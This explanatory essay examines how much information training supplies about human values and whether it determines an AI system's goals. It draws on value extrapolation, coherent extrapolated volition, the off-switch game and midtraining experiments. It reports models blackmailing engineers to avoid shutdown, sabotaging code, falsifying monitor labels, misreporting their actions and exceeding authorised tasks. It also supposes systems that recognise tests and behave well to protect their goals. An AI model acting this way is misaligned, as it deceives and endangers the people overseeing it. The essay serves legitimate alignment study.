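The options offered to raters can also hide differences in their preferences. If both responses take the same side of a question, a rater's choice between them gives no information about the rater's view on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the preferences of 15,000 people from five countries varied much more than the responses of 21 language models. The researchers therefore deliberately generated responses that differed from each other, and released 233,319 comparisons collected this way.

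*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) instead started from survey data on 156,658 people in 92 countries, sampling 100 people in each of 20 countries. Language models turned these people's answers into about 500,000 training examples, each with a realistic request, a response the person would presumably prefer and one they wouldn't. Training on one country's examples reduced a model's error on a separate measure of that country's values by up to 27.7%. In a test with 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan, the evaluators judged the trained models' responses more typical of their countries' values.

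The 500,000 generated examples contain no more information about these 2,000 people than their survey answers did. They gave 82,000 sets of answers in total, one for each of the 41 groups of questions that Agarwal and colleagues used. Converting the answers into examples also lost some of the information. A program that guessed which of five countries a person came from was right 89.4% of the time with the original answers and 78% with the generated examples.

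### Counting a model's answer as a human preference

A model's readiness to answer a question doesn't show that anyone holds the preference it describes, though a confident answer is easily mistaken for a recorded human preference, especially when nobody has asked the people concerned. In the experiment in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, three models gave a valid answer to a culturally sensitive question in all 31,500 attempts.

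A model's answer also depends on how it is asked. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict a person's answer instead of giving its own, its answers moved by an average of 0.26 on their scale.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that models can match people's average answers to single questions while their pattern of answers across questions differs from people's. Suppose half of a country approves of divorce, half is proud of its history, and the two opinions are unrelated. A model that simulates 1,000 citizens might match both proportions but make only those who disapprove of divorce proud of the country's history. The simulated citizens then come in two types instead of four, so a pair of answers carries 1 bit of information about a person instead of 2.

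A model's answer is a forecast based on information already included in the counts for pretraining and human feedback. Counting the answer as human data counts that information twice and overstates the supply. Developers can check the forecast by asking a sample of people the same question.

### Extending values to new cases

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) explains why past data can fail to settle a new case. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Then surgeons began to stop patients' hearts during transplants and restart circulation afterwards. A police AI with the old definition would arrest the surgeons. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of breakdown *model splintering*, and *value splintering* when it makes a goal or reward function invalid. They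 call the task of extending a value safely to new conditions *value extrapolation*.

Before transplants, defining death as the heart stopping or as the brain permanently failing gave the same verdict in practically every case, so records of those verdicts couldn't supply the 1 bit needed to choose between the definitions. But people also wrote about why they feared death, and someone could probably have worked out which definition mattered by reasoning from that writing. In cases like this, existing data implies the missing information.

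Stuart Armstrong gives a harder case in *Beyond the human training distribution*. An AI runs a company and has learned from examples of decisions that raised or lowered the share price. It starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue. The government bans the bears and the company closes, but the shareholders own the only existing bears, which bring them popularity and status. The AI had planned this. Armstrong expects most readers to feel that they need more thought and information to judge the plan, and says he could end up for or against it.

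Armstrong thinks people usually extend their values to such cases without disastrous results, and that a superintelligent AI would need the same skill because many of its options would be strange. But he concedes that people's conclusions may depend on which analogies they think of first. Someone who first compares the bears to pets may accept them, while someone who first thinks of servants without rights may not. If both lines of reasoning are sound, further reasoning will not reveal the right answer, and people will have to choose between them.

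This is perhaps why Armstrong has described his aim as having an AI "construct values that are reasonable extensions of human values" instead of matching ideal values that already exist. The main objection is that "reasonable" leaves most of the problem unsolved, since a developer still has to specify which extensions qualify. His argument is also conceptual, and neither the death example nor the bear example shows that a trained system could do what he wants.

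### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had matured together. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in the relevant sense Fred wants box B. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a reason to kill, and he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of what Fred wants.

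More surveys wouldn't reveal such conclusions, because nobody has reached them yet. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would derive them from a detailed model of people's minds and its knowledge of the world. Three things can go wrong:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred might end up wanting different things depending on chance or on choices he hasn't made.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred might complain if he gets a banana and also if he doesn't.
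- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to Fred as he is now.

Spread, the variation in what a person would want across realistic futures, distinguishes conclusions that reasoning could reach from preferences that don't exist yet. If Fred says yes in 800 of 1,000 equally realistic futures, his answer has 0.72 bits of uncertainty that no study of the present Fred can remove. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open in such cases and wait for people to decide.

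The terms in his short definition are hard to make precise. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page in Yudkowsky's encyclopedia Arbital, acknowledges that even "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and dependent on values. It calls the proposal far too difficult for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI limited to particular tasks.

The rule for combining people's wishes also matters, because a small error in it could be catastrophic even if the AI understood every individual perfectly. Thomas Cederborg objected to a rule under which people negotiate and, if the negotiations fail, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose 1% of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and the suffering they would cause is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, failed negotiations have an expected value of 0.99 × 1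 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, so they would do slightly better to hand over all resources in exchange for being left alone. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepted this as a sufficient reason to reject the rule.

A reader of the 2004 essay raised a different objection, that a majority's extrapolated wishes might override rights that should hold whatever anyone thinks. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them, because the belief "isn't recorded anywhere else". He admitted that the majority might win, and suggested that a Last Judge could look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. That decision supplies 1 bit, which may be unreliable. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by its interracial marriages.

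### Asking instead of knowing

A system may not need to contain the missing information if people can supply it when it is needed. Yudkowsky's proposal includes a version of this idea. When people's extrapolated wishes are too unpredictable or contradictory, a young AI "does not guess" but leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, or shuts down.

This goal arguably takes fewer bits. An AI that pursues human values on its own needs a nearly complete specification of them, and it may resist anyone who tries to fix an omission. An AI that defers to people needs to know whom to listen to, when to ask, and not to interfere with the answer or with its off switch. People then supply the rest a few bits at a time, including preferences they form later. One of MIRI's defenders made the same claim in the debate about GPT-4 but gave no figures. Researchers could test it by comparing the length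 of the shortest program that makes a pretrained model defer reliably with the length of the shortest one that makes it judge well by itself.

One doubt about deference is that it requires value judgments itself. An AI that asks about every action is useless, so a deferential AI has to know which side effects people would care about. It also has to know the difference between explaining a choice and manipulating the person who makes it, because an AI that words its questions to steer people toward particular answers learns almost nothing from those answers.

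Better knowledge of human values could also weaken a robot's reason to defer to people. Nayebi describes the *off-switch game*, in which a robot can disable its own off switch or leave the decision to a person. A rational robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain how good its plan is and treats the person's choice as evidence. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of gaining 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 20. Acting immediately is worth 4 points on average. Waiting for a person who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time is worth 6.8, so the robot waits. If the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting only 8.9, so it acts. Developers could instead train the robot to defer even when it expects the person to be wrong, but they would have to specify that as a separate goal.

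Asking also fails when the AI doesn't notice that a question is open. The police AI with the old definition of death would be confident that it should arrest the surgeons.

The number of questions an AI would need to ask could also be a problem. Nayebi's upper limit on the messages needed for agreement grows with the number of possible states of the world. He cites Aaronson's proof that the limit doesn't depend on this number when two agents have the same prior beliefs. For an error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, Aaronson's formula gives about 200,000 messages, ignoring constant factors. Both results are upper limits, so far fewer messages might be enough. But they suggest that asking works much better for an AI whose prior beliefs are already roughly like people's.

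People's own limits are harder to avoid. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that checks with people at first but keeps extending its values after they "can no longer provide guidance", when asking them supplies nothing more. People also make requests they would regret, and Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between murder and a genie granting Fred a fatal wish after warning him. Deferring to what people say now can supply unrecorded facts and new preferences, but not the conclusions they would reach after years of thought.

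### The number of missing bits

N covers ordinary judgments that most people share today, so it doesn't include conclusions from long reflection or preferences that don't exist yet. Cases without precedent still matter, because the tolerated error excludes catastrophic mistakes by a powerful system. If such a system faces between 1,000 and 10,000 new yes-or-no questions and can predict people's eventual verdict on each with 80% confidence, it lacks 0.72 bits per question, or roughly 10^3 to 10^4 bits in total. This is a guess, since nobody knows how many such questions there will be. Human feedback could easily provide that much information, but people can't supply most of it until the questions arise.

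Describing how all individuals differ could take far more bits, but a system that serves one person needs only the bits about that person and can ask for them.

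## Checking whether the information settles the system's goals

Training could supply all the information a system needs about human values and still not determine the system's goals. A signal carries information about which goal a system has only if that signal is more likely under some possible goals than others.

### Labels that fit two goals equally well

Suppose a system might end up with goal V, "do what people value", or goal R, "do what graders reward". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, shows how a label y changes their relative probability:

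P(V | y) / P(R | y) = P(V) / P(R) × P(y | V) / P(y | R)

A label adds log₂(P(y | V) / P(y | R)) bits of evidence for V over R. If V gives the label a probability of 80% and R gives it 40%, the label adds 1 bit. If both give it 80%, it adds zero bits. So if R starts out 1,000 times as likely as V, it is still 1,000 times as likely after a million labels to which both give the same probability.

Those labels may still contain a lot of information about human values. A system with either goal can use them to better predict what people approve of, but the labels don't affect which of the two goals it has.

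How many labels help to separate the goals depends on how often the goals disagree.

| Cases in which V and R predict different labels | Useful labels in a random million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | Probably none |
| Only situations that nobody labels | 0 |

At the earlier figure of 1.6 bits each, a hundred useful labels carry 160 bits, more than enough to choose between two goals. But if the usual graders produce the labels, those bits favor R, as in the earlier example of rater approval. For the labels to favor V, developers need someone who judges these cases better, such as an expert with more time.

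Developers could avoid collecting most of the million labels by asking only about cases where the goals would lead to different choices, much as the Google DeepMind experiment used questions on which its reward models disagreed. But developers have to think of these cases first, and they can't safely stage some of them, such as a system discovering that nobody can switch it off.

### An experiment with two motives

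Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a situation of this kind in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining means continuing pretraining on chosen documents before the model learns to hold conversations. The researchers invented a shipping world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk could follow the Charter, a set of rules for sharing out work that never mentions price, or it could pick the cheapest crew, a motive called Coin. They trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model, on 190 million tokens of documents about one type of clerk or the other. Then they fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same crew.

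These assignments provide zero bits of information about which motive the clerk has, so the earlier documents should determine the motive, and they did. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the Charter model followed the Charter 90% of the time and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that conflicted with the model's documents. The Charter model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. Baines and colleagues were surprised that fewer than 100,000 tokens could outweigh 190 million. The result is less surprising when measured in bits, because the other 8,028 assignments gave no evidence about the motive. If each motive leads to its own choice 95% of the time, one conflicting example provides 4.2 bits of evidence, and ten are enough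 to overturn initial odds of a trillion to one.

Bayes' rule doesn't predict all of the results. In a smaller model, the researchers replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous assignments. The scores again carried no bits about the motive. But Charter documents increased Charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after supervised fine-tuning, and the models mostly picked the cheapest crew whether or not they had read the Charter. So training can favor one of two goals that earn the same reward, in this case perhaps because comparing prices is easier than applying several rules.

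The setting is artificial, the researchers ran most conditions only once, and they expect that leading developers have better methods of midtraining.

### Stating values, matching them and acting on them

People often treat three claims about a model as one, though each needs its own evidence: that it can state human values, that its behavior matches those values in tests, and that those values determine its behavior outside the tests.

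Questions and surveys show whether a model can state human values. Barnett's argument about GPT-4 relied mostly on this kind of evidence, and MIRI's writers mostly disputed what followed from it. In the shipping experiment, such evidence revealed little about conduct. One model followed the Charter 90% of the time and another 13% of the time, but in conversation they knew its clauses about equally well and endorsed it about equally often. Even a model's reasoning can mislead. After reinforcement learning, one model sometimes quoted the Charter word for word while working through an assignment, then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

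To find out whether a model's behavior matches human values, developers have to put it in situations where it could act either way, and the results may hold only for similar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests that placed models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, where some of them blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had trained its Claude 4 models to behave well mostly through human feedback on conversations that involved no tools. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that this had been enough for models used mainly for chat but not for agents. A summary on the blog ice-ice-bear (2026) gives a blackmail rate of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and 0% for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, a large improvement on one test.

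Whether values govern a model's conduct elsewhere is the hardest claim to check, because no set of tests covers every situation. Developers can still make tests more demanding in ways that separate possible goals:

- They can raise the price of acting on a value. When Baines and colleagues made the Charter's choice more expensive, the model trained only on ambiguous assignments kept choosing it. The model that had seen 164 conflicting ones gave it up more often as the price rose.
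- They can test rules that training never demonstrated. After fine-tuning on examples that used five of the Charter's seven clauses, a model that had read the whole Charter followed the other two 53% of the time. A model that had never read it did so 19% of the time.
- They can change a detail that should make no difference. The alignment researcher Owain Evans, whose interview Qureshi summarizes, describes asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. An impartial forecaster would give the same estimate each time, so the answers are evidence of a bias that a single question wouldn't reveal.

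Looking inside the network could also help distinguish goals that produce the same behavior, because they may activate different internal features, like the ones researchers linked to emergent misalignment.

### Whether training text changes conduct

The shipping experiment suggests that when labels are consistent with more than one motive, documents from earlier in training can determine which one the system learns. Other experiments test whether the content of ordinary pretraining text affects behavior in the same way.

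An early study, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens. In the most successful method, a program scored each sentence for offensive content and put a marker for "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learned from all the text, and the researchers could then prompt it for the good kind with the "good" marker. The average toxicity score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Models that received this feedback only in the last half or tenth of training did worse, although they also received less of it. The model trained with this method could still produce offensive text, and its scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of increasingly hostile prompts, without leveling off.

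*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training text about AI affects how an AI behaves. It trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model had ordinary web text, and another had the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. The AI systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered two possible actions. The bad action always had some appeal for an AI, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

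| Training text | Bad choices on questions that the added documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% shifts the odds by about 3 bits. The model also improved on questions that the added documents didn't cover, so it hadn't just memorized answers. All four models then had the same further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%. But picking one of two described actions is very different from acting, and the further training didn't include the reinforcement learning that developers now use for reasoning.

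In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, OpenAI researchers tried the same documents on three copies of a larger model, the size of the company's 2025 reasoning model o4-mini. One copy read about 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, another read as many about badly behaved AI, and the third read neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In most chat tests, the two copies that had read the documents scored about the same as each other, and at least as well as the third. In tests where the copies acted as agents, their averages didn't differ significantly.

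If opposite documents have the same effect, the effect can't depend on which choice the AI in them made. The researchers suggest that both sets made alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behavior from later training. They also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Their results make it doubtful that Tice and colleagues' large effect would survive the training of a leading model, but they don't rule out an effect from other kinds of text.

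Anthropic's work gives more reason for optimism that the choice of training text can help. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company attributes the blackmail mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a secondhand summary, reports that training on good responses cut the rate in one blackmail test from 22% to 15%, and that training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning included cut it to 3%. The zero-bits result suggests this is because a refusal alone is consistent with a model that cares about the victim, one that fears detection, or one that has merely learned to avoid this scenario. A refusal with reasons is consistent with fewer of these, provided that the stated reasons influence the model's conduct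 and not just its explanations.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Deployed and nearly deployed systems still fall short of their developers' standards. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a July 2026 report with four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

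The model's behavior in these tests differed from what OpenAI wanted, but this doesn't show that training supplied too few bits about values. The instruction "Ask before you go beyond the task" takes about 30 bits at one bit per character, and a pretrained model could probably explain why people want this. To report its actions honestly, a model mainly needs a record of them. Judging whether a particular action falls within a vague request is harder, so the model may have lacked some information there.

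Other causes would produce the same failures. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks. A grader that rewarded finished tasks without checking how the model did them could have produced both the persistence and the overreach. Jain mentioned a trade-off but didn't identify the cause.

To help distinguish the explanations, developers could show the model records of its unauthorized actions in separate conversations and ask whether the user had permitted them. If the model usually answered correctly, it had the information but didn't act on it. If it usually answered wrongly, a lack of information would be a plausible cause.

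Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to give the same base model more reinforcement learning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Better results on the same tests would be good evidence about how the model acts in similar situations, but weaker evidence about its goals, especially if OpenAI had trained it on cases like those in the tests. A model that had learned only to pass would do equally well. OpenAI doesn't seem to rely on its models' goals alone. It had paused training its most capable systems, and Bloomberg reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

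### A hopeful reading and a doubtful one

On the hopeful reading, imitation makes human-like motives the easiest ones for a system to acquire. A model that predicts the writing of kind people needs some representation of kindness, which it can reuse when it starts to act. The goal of doing what graders reward would be a less natural fit, because graders play no part in most of what people write. When labels fit both goals equally well, the system therefore learns the human-like one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites studies in which internal directions for character traits emerged early in training and persisted. Good conduct may also spread once training encourages it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests,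 including some outside the training areas and some under adversarial pressure.

One weakness of this reading is that human-like motives aren't always good. People flatter, cheat and blackmail, and many students and employees do whatever earns a good grade. Pretraining text contains all of this, along with the stories about evil AI that Anthropic blames.

On the doubtful reading, training generally can't distinguish between the goals that matter, and where it can, flawed graders often favor the wrong one. The head start also has to last through a lot of reinforcement learning, which weakened the effect of earlier documents in both the shipping experiment and OpenAI's. A capable system might recognize behavioral tests and behave well in them to protect its goals, in which case the tests would supply no bits. Tice and colleagues suggest that good pretraining might reduce this risk by giving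 a model acceptable goals before it can protect bad ones, but they haven't tested this.

The two readings differ mainly on how large the head start is relative to the evidence against it. A few examples of graders rewarding the wrong thing can outweigh a head start of a million to one. A hopeful reader therefore has to believe that such examples are very rare, that real models learn much less from them than an ideal learner would, or that the head start is hundreds of bits. The shipping experiment is evidence against a head start that large, at least for motives that a model learns from 190 million tokens of documents. Motives that appear throughout trillions of tokens of human writing might be much harder to dislodge.

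### The share of bits that separates the goals

The last figure needed for the comparison is the share of supplied bits that affects the system's goals and not just its knowledge. This share depends on which goals developers need to rule out. Many labels help to rule out a careless character, because it gives bad answers to ordinary questions, but few or none help to rule out R, because R differs from V only where graders are wrong or absent.

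For goals like R, the share is roughly 0 to 2%. It is zero if the goals differ only in situations that nobody labels, and 2% is the share of conflicting examples in the shipping experiment. Using 2% for real training is a guess, and the share there could easily be one in 10,000. Human feedback supplies 10^3 to 10^6 bits about values, so 2% would be 20 to 20,000 bits, and one in 10,000 would be at most 100 bits. These bits help only if the people who supply them judge the disputed cases correctly.
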